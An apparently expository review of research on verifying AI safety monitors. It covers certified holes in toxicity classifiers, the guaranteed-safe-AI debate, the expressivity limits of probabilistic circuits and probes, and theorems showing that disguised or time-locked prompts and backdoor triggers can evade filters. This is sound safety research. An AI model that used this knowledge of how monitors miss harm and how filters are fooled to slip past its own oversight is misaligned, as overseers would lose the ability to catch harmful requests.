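A box can also contain sentences that it shouldn't. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase a message from a user who likes chatting to humans and asks "are you one?" Vicuna produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, not whether the listener is a robot. A box around both versions requires the network to treat them alike. A verifier can then prove that the network meets the specification even though the specification is wrong.

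A harmless sentence inside a box meant to contain only dangerous ones causes a false alarm, while a dangerous sentence inside a box meant to contain only safe ones gets through, wrongly certified as safe.

Training a network on such boxes can also make it flag too many sentences. With the largest encoder in the study, training on boxes that included Vicuna's paraphrases raised the share of robot questions the network caught from 87 to 99.8 per cent, but lowered the share of its flags that were correct from 97 to 60 per cent. The boxes for this encoder were vastly larger than those for the smallest one, so they probably contained many unrelated sentences.

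### Harm as a region of activations

Kezins and colleagues applied this approach to safety monitors. They replaced paraphrases with a large collection of known harmful prompts and defined harm as a region around the activations that those prompts produce inside the monitor.

They first ran the prompts through the monitor and recorded the vector x that reaches its final layer. This layer computes the score

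f(x) = σ(w · x + b),

where σ is the same squashing function that probes use. Next, they drew a box around the recorded vectors, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ on each axis. Finally, they checked whether the lowest score anywhere in the box exceeds the threshold τ.

Since σ always rises with its input, the lowest score lies at one corner of the box. This worst-case point x* has

- xᵢ* = lᵢ if wᵢ ≥ 0,
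- xᵢ* = uᵢ if wᵢ < 0.

If f(x*) is greater than τ, the final layer flags every point in the box, and the calculation is a certificate. Otherwise x* is a hole, a point inside the harmful region that the monitor would not flag.

For example, let w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and τ = 0.5, and let x₁ lie between 0.5 and 1. If x₂ can be anything from 0 to 1, the worst-case point is (0.5, 1), where w · x + b = 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. The score there is 0.38, which is below τ, so the box has a hole. If x₂ goes only from 0 to 0.3, the worst-case point is (0.5, 0.3), where w · x + b = 0.2. The score there is 0.55, which is above τ, so the smaller box can be certified even though the monitor is the same.

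The result therefore depends heavily on how tightly the box fits. Kezins and colleagues rotated the axes to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most, which makes the box smaller. They rotated the weights the same way, so the scores did not change and the check remained exact. They tested one box around all the prompts and separate boxes around clusters of similar prompts.

They also modelled harm as a mixture of bell curves, which gives a probability in place of a yes-or-no answer. Suppose component c has weight π_c, mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c. Then w · x + b follows a bell curve with mean m_c = w · μ_c + b and variance v_c = wᵀΣ_c w. If F(z) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of z, the probability that the monitor flags a vector from the mixture is

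Σ π_c F((m_c − t)/√v_c), where t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

In the example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, with means 0.75 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 each. Then m = 0.5, v = 0.3125 and t = 0, so the monitor flags 81 per cent of the modelled prompts. The paper calls this probability coverage, and it can be high even when the monitor's box has a hole.

### Three classifiers and their holes

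The researchers trained three classifiers, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, on AEGIS 2.0, a dataset of safe and unsafe exchanges. They drew the regions around 10,000 harmful records from Toxigen, a machine-written dataset of hateful text, so "harm" in this study means toxicity. The certificates would not cover harms involving weapons or privacy.

The thresholds were set using 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from Toxigen. The main threshold gives the best balance between misses and false alarms on these records. A second, stricter threshold is low enough that the classifier catches all 100 harmful ones. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

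| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Harmful test records caught | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Harmless test records flagged | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Hole in the single box | yes | yes | yes |
| Hole in the clustered boxes | yes | yes | yes |
| Coverage under the bell-curve model | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Strict threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Harmless test records flagged | 59% | 83% | 3% |
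| Coverage under the bell-curve model | 100% | 98% | 80% |

Every configuration of boxes had a hole at both thresholds. Kezins and colleagues conclude that none of the classifiers offers a strict guarantee, no matter how well it does on tests, and that red-teaming cannot replace verification. They describe the rise in coverage at the strict threshold as a dramatic improvement, but BERT and GPT-2 did this by flagging most harmless records.

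### What the holes mean

Running the classifiers on the 10,000 harmful records used to draw the regions would have exposed some of the holes without any proof, and would also have shown which texts the classifiers missed. The lowest score among these records was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds. The single box encloses all of these records, so it had to contain a hole. Llama had caught all 100 harmful test records and failed only on this larger set.

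The clustered boxes are harder to interpret. The clustering algorithm leaves out isolated points, so the lowest-scoring records may lie outside every box. If they do, the proof revealed a hole that the records alone did not, but that hole may not correspond to any real prompt.

Boxes with many dimensions tend to have such holes. Suppose a monitor multiplies each of 100 features by 0.1, sums the results, and adds 3. Each feature ranges from −1 to 1. If the features are independent and spread evenly over that range, the total averages 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.58, so it falls below 0 less than once in a million times. But in the worst corner of the box every feature is −1 and the total is 3 − 10 = −7, so the proof turns up a hole that real inputs would almost never come near.

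Some points in the boxes also belong to harmless text. On unseen records, the single GPT-2 box contained 83 per cent of the harmful ones, but only 56 per cent of the records inside it were harmful. To satisfy the specification, a monitor would have to wrongly flag the harmless records in the box.

Llama's box had the opposite fault, containing only 23 per cent of unseen harmful records. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to the larger model spreading its representations of harm over a wide area, but the number of dimensions would cause much of the problem anyway. On any one axis, a new vector has only about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. But Llama's vectors have 4,096 axes, and if these were independent, a new vector would stay within the range on all of them only 44 per cent of the time. A certificate for this box would not have covered most new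 toxic prompts.

The coverage figures have problems too. GPT-2 separated harmful from harmless records worst of the three, yet it had the highest coverage. If Llama flagged only 80 per cent of such prompts, its chance of catching 100 out of 100 would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. Unless the test records were unusually easy, the bell curves must describe Llama's activations badly. The researchers had to use curves that ignore correlations between features, because 10,000 records are too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for a model of that size. They acknowledge that this may misstate how widely the harmful activations spread. Counting how many of the 10,000 records each classifier flags would measure detection more directly, without modelling the activations.

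Kezins and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They think the low-scoring records confirm that the holes reflect real misclassifications rather than just artefacts of loose boxes. That is a fair defence of the finding that the classifiers fail, but it weakens the claim that verification was necessary to discover it. They also accept that nobody can turn a hole back into text, because the final vector compresses the whole prompt. They see this as a benefit in one respect, because an attacker who learns of a hole can't easily use it.

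The proof covers only the final layer, and the researchers describe a proof that includes the encoder as an open problem. If the encoder placed a disguised harmful request among harmless ones, the monitor would miss it even though the certificate would still be valid.

The researchers trained all three classifiers themselves, for one or two passes through the data. The study therefore doesn't show that the monitors companies use have similar holes, though any monitor that misses even one known harmful prompt would fail the same single-box test. The method takes little compute, about four hours of GPU time for everything. It would be most useful for checking whether a later version of a monitor still flags a region that an earlier version flagged, because this can be checked without claiming that the region contains all harm or only harm.

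### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The same difficulty is central to a broader argument about formal verification and AI safety. "Guaranteed safe AI" is a family of proposals in which a verifier must check a powerful AI's outputs before they reach the world. The verifier uses a world model, which describes what each output would cause, and a safety specification, which states what must not happen. A monitor that judges text or actions before they take effect has a similar role, though most monitors have no explicit world model.

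*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. For example, engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander. Their proof ruled out certain bugs, but it did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor. Dickson therefore does not expect strong guarantees that a drone will never hurt anyone, or proofs that a chatbot will never misinform.

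Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used program for testing software, makes a related argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Errors can enter between any two of the properties people want, the specification, the program that implements it, and reality. A proof shows that the program meets the specification, but someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which threats matter and why, but supports formal verification as one method among several and objects mainly to exaggerated claims about it.

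Defenders reply that a useful specification doesn't have to capture everything people mean by harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends specifying, for one particular use, a conservative set of states the system may enter. A model can be correct without being precise, for instance if it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. In one design, the verifier needs to prove only that a simpler backup controller could still recover if it took over within the next couple of steps, not that the advanced controller is safe.

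The same response applies this idea to biology. It is impossible in practice to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, but to show that it can't infect human cells, it might be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the cells' surface and prove that no pair lets the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. According to the response, the full plan, which includes finding antibodies against the sequences it flags, is beyond current abilities.

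A text monitor could be similarly conservative, but it would then reject many harmless questions, as Fable 5's early block on almost all biology questions did. Even that broad rule can't be verified exactly, because "biology question" has no formal definition either.

The defenders concede this point for language. The response says that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because "natural language is such an open domain that formally specifying safety seems intractable". It recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and secure software, where people have good scientific models. A commenter on the response asks how anyone could specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. The closest the response comes to an answer is a limit on how much information the AI can convey. If a verifier has proved that a solution is correct and unique, the AI can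 choose only whether to give it or withhold it, so its choice conveys at most one bit. This avoids having to define manipulation, but it rules out ordinary conversation.

Another commenter, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but use the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. The commenter calls the agenda "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Others reply that the proposals were less than two years old and that funded projects were under way.

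Steve Omohundro, a co-author of two papers that propose such guarantees, responds to the talk in a further comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Omohundro agrees that verifying large transformers is unlikely to be practical. The proposal instead puts a gatekeeper between the AI and its actions. The AI can compute a solution by any method, but it must supply a proof that the solution meets the specification, and the gatekeeper only has to check that proof. Omohundro also thinks that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, and that more powerful AIs will find whatever weaknesses it has.

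Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro disagree most sharply about machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds understood one of Omohundro's papers to require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, and said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that nobody had proposed that. He said a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the only proof required would be that the machine never makes anything else.

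The list makes a proof possible because checking whether a sequence is on it requires no judgement about harm. The board has already made that judgement, and if it approves a dangerous sequence, the machine will make that sequence and the proof will still be valid. Rules about an agent's typed actions work the same way, since a company can list the tools and folders the agent may use. A monitor for open conversation can't rely on such a list, because nobody can write down in advance every sentence people should be free to exchange.

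## How much detection is lost with a less expressive model?

Even if someone could specify harm exactly, a verifiable monitor would be a poor choice if it missed far more harm than a neural one. Decision trees and rules trained to be verifiable lost up to 10 percentage points of accuracy on spam and malware detection, where the features are few and well understood, and text is likely to be harder.

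### How large a circuit has to be

A probabilistic circuit can represent any distribution over yes-or-no features if it is large enough, because it can have a separate branch for every possible input. With 50 features that would take about 10¹⁵ branches, so the question is how closely a circuit of practical size can approximate the distribution.

*On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) uses total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, to measure how close two distributions P and Q are. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. If a circuit Q is within 0.01 of the true distribution P of harmful prompts, a detection rate computed from Q is within one percentage point of the true rate.

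They prove that building an approximation closer than 1/4 is NP-hard in general, for any kind of model that can compute marginals quickly. The proof turns a logical formula f, with variables X₁ to Xₙ, into a distribution. It adds a variable Y and lets P choose evenly among all the settings that satisfy

(Y and f) or (not Y and X₁ and … and Xₙ).

If nothing satisfies f, only one setting remains, and Y is false in it, so P(Y) = 0. If three settings satisfy f, there are four settings in all and P(Y) = 3/4. P(Y) is at least 1/2 whenever f can be satisfied. A model within 1/4 of P must therefore give Y a probability above 1/4 if f can be satisfied and below 1/4 if it can't. Computing the model's marginal probability of Y would show whether f can be satisfied, and no known algorithm can determine that quickly for every formula.

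The theorem covers circuits, hidden Markov models and any future model that computes marginals quickly, but it is a worst-case result. Its hard distributions come from logic puzzles, and nobody has shown that harmful prompts follow similar distributions.

Requiring a circuit to be deterministic makes its most probable input easy to find, but can also make the circuit exponentially larger. Leland and Choi's example uses n × n grids of bits. A grid qualifies if an odd number of its rows, an odd number of its columns, or both have entries that add up to a multiple of 3. A circuit whose size grows only as n² can represent a distribution over the qualifying grids, with one branch for rows and one for columns. But some grids qualify both ways and activate both branches, which determinism forbids. Any deterministic, decomposable circuit that comes within about 1/16 of this distribution grows exponentially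 with n.

Earlier researchers had found related gaps. Leland and Choi report that Bova and colleagues proved that circuits for some logical functions need to be exponentially larger if they must be deterministic, and that de Colnet and Mengel showed that approximating some functions requires a similar increase in size. Martens and Medabalimi found a function that decomposable circuits can approximate arbitrarily closely only if they are exponentially large. The newer theorems show that allowing a fixed error in the distribution doesn't remove the problem.

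A small total variation distance may not be enough for a monitor, because harmful prompts are rare. If one kind of attack makes up one prompt in 100,000, a circuit can give it a probability of zero and still be only 0.00001 away from the true distribution.

### Mixing probabilities and adding logits

Worst-case theorems can't show how well circuits handle ordinary text. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* finds that circuits are worse than Transformers at predicting the next token, and attributes the gap to two parts of the circuits' design.

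One is the output. A circuit has k fixed distributions over the vocabulary and predicts a weighted average of them:

p(token | text) = Σ p(z | text) p(token | z),

where z runs over k hidden states. A Transformer adds up logits and then converts the totals into probabilities, which amounts to multiplying pieces of evidence.

Suppose the next word is "cat", "dog" or "car", and the text gives two clues. The word is probably an animal, which suggests probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. It also probably starts with "c", which suggests 0.48, 0.04 and 0.48. Any mixture (weighted average) of the two lists gives "cat" a probability of 0.48. Adding the logits multiplies the lists and rescales the result, which gives "cat" 0.86. Text often has only one likely next word, so a language model needs to make confident predictions like this.

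To isolate the effect, the researchers swapped the output layers. They gave a hidden Markov model a logit output, computed from the logarithms of its hidden states' probabilities, and gave a two-layer Transformer a mixture output. They trained all four models on three datasets:

- a list of English words, where the task was to predict the last letter,
- Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with about 18,000 training sequences of 64 tokens,
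- a subset of WikiText-103, which is taken from Wikipedia, with 200,000 sequences of 128 tokens.

In both families, the logit version had a lower loss than the mixture version on every dataset. On Penn Treebank, the hidden Markov model with logits did about as well as the ordinary Transformer. On WikiText-103, it did better than the Transformer with a mixture output but worse than the ordinary Transformer.

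The evidence from the Transformers is better controlled, because both versions had the same number of parameters. The logit output roughly doubled the size of the hidden Markov model, from 6.5 to 12.9 million parameters at the largest setting, so some of its improvement may come from size. The logit output also makes exact verification harder, because the hidden Markov model is no longer a circuit of sums and products and the fast methods for computing exact marginals no longer apply.

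### A fixed tree of interactions

The models also differ in how they combine earlier tokens. A Transformer uses attention to compute from the text which tokens influence each other, while a circuit with structured decomposability combines its variables according to a binary tree that its designers fix in advance.

The researchers compare the two using *separation rank*, which measures how richly a function combines two groups of variables, A and B. It is the smallest R for which

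f(a, b) = g₁(a)h₁(b) + … + g_R(a)h_R(b).

A rank of 1 means that the function is a score for A multiplied by a score for B. If f is 1 when two tokens are the same and 0 when they differ, each token in a vocabulary of 500 needs its own term, so the rank is 500. The same function for two strings of 16 tokens has rank 500¹⁶.

In a circuit, each branch of the tree connects to the rest through d channels, so the rank between a branch and everything outside it is at most d. If a 32-token sequence repeats its first half and the top of the tree separates the two halves, the rank between them is at most d, which is far too low for copying. If the tree instead pairs each token with its copy, the two halves connect in 16 places and the limit rises to d¹⁶.

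The paper's main theorem generalises this example. For any such circuit, some division of the variables has a limit about as high as the rank that earlier work derived for Transformers. The researchers conclude that circuits can match Transformers on the right division, but their proof gives only an upper limit and doesn't show that a circuit reaches it.

Their experiment on copying supports the idea more directly. They trained circuits with two different trees, and a Transformer with 4 million parameters, on sequences made of random tokens and copies. The table gives the average loss per token, where lower is better.

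| Data | Circuit that pairs neighbours | Circuit that pairs distant tokens | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token repeated at once | 3.16 | 6.28 | 3.02 |
| First half repeated as second half | 6.30 | 3.14 | 3.02 |

A circuit nearly matched the Transformer when it had the right tree, but its loss was about twice as high with the wrong one. Half the tokens are copies, so we would expect roughly this loss from a model that had not learned to copy at all.

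It is less clear whether this matters much for real text. The researchers also trained Transformers whose attention had to follow a fixed tree. On Penn Treebank, their losses were 3.83 and 3.87, compared with 3.82 for ordinary attention, so fixing the pattern raised the loss only slightly. As the researchers acknowledge, the paper's evidence for this second bottleneck therefore comes mainly from artificial data.

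One way to relax the fixed tree is to join several circuits with different trees under a single sum. For functions that switch between two patterns needing different trees, such circuits can provably be far more compact than any circuit with one tree. Joining circuits this way reduced the loss from 6.22 to 5.43 on a mixture of the two copying tasks and from 6.98 to 6.76 on questions about air travel, but the loss on Penn Treebank stayed at 6.53.

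A loss of 6.53 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 690 words, and the Transformer's 3.82 to choosing among about 46. These figures give only a rough idea of the gap, because they come from separate experiments that may have used different vocabularies, and because the circuits were tiny, with only eight channels per node.

The researchers suggest narrowing the gap with outputs that go beyond mixing probabilities, or with better training methods for circuits that combine several trees. Either approach would give up something that a verifiable monitor might need. For instance, combining several trees generally means losing the quick way to compute a monitor's exact detection rate.

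### Detecting harm with larger and larger networks

A monitor only has to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, which might take much less expressive power than predicting the next word. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how well probes make this distinction on 20 models of different sizes from five families. They trained the probes on between 32 and 1 million labelled examples.

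They built six datasets in which each example has a twin that differs only in the words that decide the label. For instance, a request for a printer that can produce passable twenty-pound notes has a twin about stage money. They measure probe error, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example below a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

One task was to tell true statements from false ones. With a million labels, the error of the all-layer probe that Cunningham and colleagues designed fell from 0.18 on a network with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion. The errors for the seven networks in this family, Qwen2.5, lie close to the curve

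E(N) = 0.15 × N^−0.22,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the network multiplies the error by about 0.86.

With only D labels, the expected error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N),

where B is about 3,400 for this task. The last fraction is 1 when there are no labels, which gives an error of 0.5, and it approaches 0 as labels accumulate. For a network with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels, the formula gives 0.14. Larger networks also need fewer labels. The smallest needed 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, and the largest needed 240.

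The next table covers all six tasks. The errors come from curves fitted to results with a million labels, and the last two columns give the number of labels needed to reduce the error to 0.10.

| Task | Error, 0.5 billion | Error, 72 billion | Labels needed, 3 billion | Labels needed, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1,400 | 120 |
| Agreement with a false claim | 0.15 | 0.02 | 2,800 | 780 |
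| False statement | 0.17 | 0.06 | not reached | 2,900 |
| Breach of a given policy clause | 0.14 | 0.06 | 410,000 | 88,000 |
| Harmful request hidden in an agent's data | 0.11 | 0.04 | 15,000 | 1,300 |
| Harmful request inside a jailbreak | 0.20 | 0.07 | not reached | 20,000 |

More data can't fully make up for a weaker network. On two of the tasks, the 3-billion-parameter network didn't reach an error of 0.10 even with a million labels.

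The difference would look larger at the low false positive rates that companies need. If the scores of harmful and harmless examples follow bell curves of equal width, then at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a probe with an error of 0.18 would catch about 4 per cent of harmful examples, and one with an error of 0.056 would catch about 20 per cent. Both figures are low partly because Wu and Wei made the twins hard to tell apart, and ordinary harmful prompts are probably easier to detect.

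Their models also had not been further trained as assistants, unlike most models that companies deploy. When they used a simpler probe on the assistant versions of the same seven networks, the errors were 13 to 40 per cent lower.

### More power in the probe

Wu and Wei also tested more expressive probes. With a million labels, replacing the linear probe on one layer with small neural networks of up to 256 hidden units made almost no difference on average across 13 models. Their all-layer probe, which has many more weights than a probe of a single token, did better by 0.08 on the smallest Qwen2.5 network but by less than 0.005 on the two largest.

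In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) added expressive power to probes one step at a time. Their probes can multiply activations together, which a linear probe can't. Suppose z₁ is 1 for switching something on and −1 for switching it off, and z₂ is 1 for a hazard and −1 for a safety system. Switching on a hazard and switching off a safety system are both harmful, and the other two combinations are harmless. Any linear score has the same average over the two harmful cases as over the two harmless ones, so it can't separate them. The product z₁z₂ can, because it is 1 in both harmful cases and −1 in both harmless ones.

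Their polynomial probe computes

s = w₀ + w · z + Σ λ₂ᵣ(u₂ᵣ · z)² + … + Σ λₙᵣ(uₙᵣ · z)ⁿ,

where z is the average of the network's activations over the prompt, and each sum has 64 terms. The first two terms are a linear probe. The researchers train that first, freeze it, train the squared terms on top, freeze those, and continue up to the fifth power. A developer can stop after any step, or compute the higher powers only for prompts on which the earlier ones are unsure. Used in this second way, the probe often did as well as the full polynomial while costing little more than a linear probe.

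The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many jailbreaks. The second column is for a separate probe that uses only products of two activations, which gives some idea of how much the first added step helps detection.

| Network | Linear | Pairs only | Neural probe | Fifth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
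| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The full polynomial scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe, and on Gemma it had about 257 times as many weights. Adding a term sometimes lowered the score, and scores levelled off in a test that continued to the tenth power.

Some gains were larger than the average. On Gemma, accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points for prompts seeking private information about individuals and for prompts involving stereotypes. The polynomial also performed better on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations that it was not trained on, it wrongly flagged 8.0 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 12.5 per cent for the linear probe.

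These gains come with harder verification. Finding the lowest value of a quadratic function over a box of activations is NP-hard in general, unlike finding a linear probe's lowest score. Even adding only quadratic terms therefore removes the guarantee of a quick exact check.

### Where a monitor's expressive power lies

Other experiments indicate that much of a linear probe's accuracy comes from the network it reads. Wu and Wei found that a probe on the first layer of a Qwen2.5 network did little better than guessing, with errors of 0.40 to 0.48. Probes worked best on a layer 64 to 80 per cent of the way through the network.

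Larger networks also have more activations, so a probe on a larger network has more weights. That could explain some, but not all, of the improvement with size. Wu and Wei also probed saved versions of one network, OLMo-3 7B, from different points in its training. Every probe had the same number of weights, yet the error fell from 0.29 after 10,000 training steps to 0.11 in the released model.

A linear probe on a 72-billion-parameter network is in effect a 72-billion-parameter monitor whose last step is easy to check. Making that last step more complicated changes the results by about a point, while replacing the network with a small one can triple the error or more. The part a developer can easily verify therefore contributes little of the monitor's expressive power.

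In a comparison by Oldfield and colleagues, a linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.9 on WildGuardMix, while Llama Guard 3, a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.9. It is easy to overlook that the probe used activations from Gemma, a model with 27 billion parameters, and that the researchers trained only the probe on this dataset.

A developer could instead put the probe on a network small enough to verify, such as TinyBERT, which has 14.5 million parameters. If Wu and Wei's curves continued down to that size, the error would be about 0.37 for false statements and 0.31 for harmful requests, not far from guessing. This is a long extrapolation, since their smallest network was 34 times larger than TinyBERT. The loss of detection could still be severe, although a small network trained entirely for detection should do better than a probe on a small general-purpose one.

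### When the features are meaningful

Simpler models can match complex ones when the features are already meaningful, which is the best argument for using them. Boosted trees trained for verification lost at most 3 percentage points of accuracy on such data. If someone found equally good features for text, a simple monitor might lose little accuracy.

Wu and Wei trained a classifier that uses only the words and short phrases in a text, ignoring most of their order. On 14 public safety datasets, it scored between 0.70 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The all-layer probe on a network with 7 billion parameters scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on the same datasets. On some of them, the simpler classifier apparently loses almost no detection. If the classifier is a weighted sum of word counts, a developer could also verify the whole monitor, starting from the text, because it doesn't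 depend on a large network.

Wu and Wei conclude instead that these datasets are too easy, because individual words reveal the labels. They designed their own dataset to prevent this, but found it difficult. While a language model was writing their harmful requests, the pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered those with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. Editing reduced the difference to 7,377. In a fifth of their jailbreak examples, the request is written in a simple code, so the words that might reveal the label don't appear in plain text.

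Both views may be right about different users. A careless person asking for something dangerous may well use words that reveal the danger, and real traffic isn't made up of harmful and harmless requests carefully matched to look alike. A word-based monitor could therefore catch many careless requests. It would do much worse on requests whose harm depends on how ordinary words are combined, which developers also rely on monitors to catch.

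Features better than words would probably have to come from a learned model that reads the text, as in a hybrid monitor, and that model would then have to be expressive. The argument for simple models is stronger for monitoring agents' tool calls, which require less interpretation.

None of these studies compares a tractable monitor with a classifier that a company uses, on the same traffic and at the same false positive rate. They give good reasons to expect a loss on disguised or technical requests, but they don't measure its size.

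## Do guarantees hold when an adversary chooses the inputs?

Even an exactly calculated detection rate holds only for the distribution of inputs used to calculate it. The spam filter's rate no longer held once spammers bought old accounts. In the extreme case, an attacker finds one prompt the monitor misses and keeps sending it, so the monitor then misses everything the attacker sends.

A weaker guarantee still holds if attackers can change the distribution of prompts only by a limited amount. If no prompt is more than K times as likely to come from the attacker as from the original distribution p, the miss rate under attack is at most K times the miss rate under p. With K = 50, a miss rate of one in a million becomes at most 50 in a million. But if the attacker always sends a prompt that has probability 10⁻¹² under p, K is 10¹² and the guarantee is useless, because the limit on the miss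 rate is above 100%.

A worst-case proof holds for every input in the set it covers, however often an attacker sends each one. If a monitor provably flags every input in a set R, the attacker's success rate is at most the share of their inputs that fall outside R. Attackers choose that share too, so the value of the proof depends on how hard it is to leave R. Leaving R is hard for malware writers if R is defined by a library import that their program needs, but easy for attackers who only have to reword a question.

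### Models that no fast filter can protect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no prompt filter that uses little compute can work. A prompt filter is an input monitor that reads a prompt and either rejects it or passes it on.

Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that take a set number of sequential computing steps to open. The proof uses a puzzle from 1996, which is secure if nobody can find a shortcut for repeatedly squaring a number modulo the product of two large primes, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have long believed this but have not proved it.

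The theorem starts from any language model M and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. There is then an altered model M′ and a source of attack prompts with three properties:

- For every harmful prompt in a given set, the attacker can quickly make a disguised version, and M′ responds to it almost exactly as M would to the original.
- On innocent prompts, M′ nearly always behaves just like M.
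- No filter that takes far fewer than t^ε steps can tell the attack prompts from innocent ones much better than by guessing. Here t is roughly the model's running time per token, and ε is a constant between 0 and 1.

Ball and colleagues don't give a value for ε. If ε were 1/2, then ignoring constant factors, a model that takes a trillion steps would defeat filters that take far fewer than a million. A monitor that uses a hundredth of the model's computation would take ten billion steps, so the theorem might not cover it.

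Two further theorems cover filters that can run longer than the model, up to any polynomial amount of time. Both require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key that the attacker uses to encrypt requests. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Such filters fail if someone can build a watermark that survives the same kinds of rewriting.

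The theorem about output filters covers even filters that run for longer than the model, but its proof constructs the definition of harm along with the model, and nobody can evaluate that definition in a reasonable time. The theorem therefore has little bearing on harmful outputs that an expert can recognise, such as a recipe for a weapon. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are more concerned about outputs whose consequences are hard to judge, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

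### What the theorems imply for monitors

The theorems prove that such models can exist, but not that any company has one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof is contrived, but say that artificial-looking weaknesses have foreshadowed real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. In a more familiar version of the problem, which requires no cryptography, a capable model may understand a code or a roundabout description that a weaker monitor does not.

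Developers also have several ways to avoid the main theorem's conditions. M′ answers a disguised prompt as M would answer the plain one, so a monitor that reads the answer could still catch the harm. A probe reads the model's activations, whereas the filters in the theorem can send the model test prompts but cannot see its activations. M′ must decode a hidden request before acting on it, and a probe might detect the result, though this is not guaranteed. The theorem also doesn't apply if users can choose only from a short list of prompts, because a small set leaves no room to hide a message.

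A developer could also make the monitor about as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer could then use the monitor in place of the model, and would still need to make sure the monitor was safe. The first objection is weaker if the monitor is a classifier, since a large network trained only to give verdicts can't write software or answer questions.

None of this favours exact monitors over learned ones. If a filter flags 0.1 per cent of innocent prompts and can't tell attacks from innocent prompts, it also flags about 0.1 per cent of attacks, whether it is a small neural network or a probabilistic circuit. If anything, the main theorem is a bigger problem for simple monitors, because it covers monitors that are far smaller and faster than the model they guard. A tree or circuit that a computer can check quickly will usually fit that description, whereas a developer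 can enlarge a neural monitor until it rivals the guarded model.

### Hidden triggers in trees and circuits

A defender who can look inside a model may still be unable to detect an attack. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies defenders who have a complete description of a model that someone may have sabotaged. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger, and almost nowhere else. For example, a saboteur might alter a monitor so that it clears one harmful prompt.

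They define a game for any class F of functions that give yes-or-no answers:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

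F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best possible confidence is 1 minus a constant times dε, or one half if that is larger. The number d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender relearns the function from several small random samples, and the learned versions vote on the suspicious input. The attacker's change is so rare that most samples miss it, so the vote usually gives the original answer. But this strategy can take exponential time.

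When a defender has only realistic computing time, the structure of the class affects whether it can succeed. Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. The proof assumes standard cryptography, including a way to scramble a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

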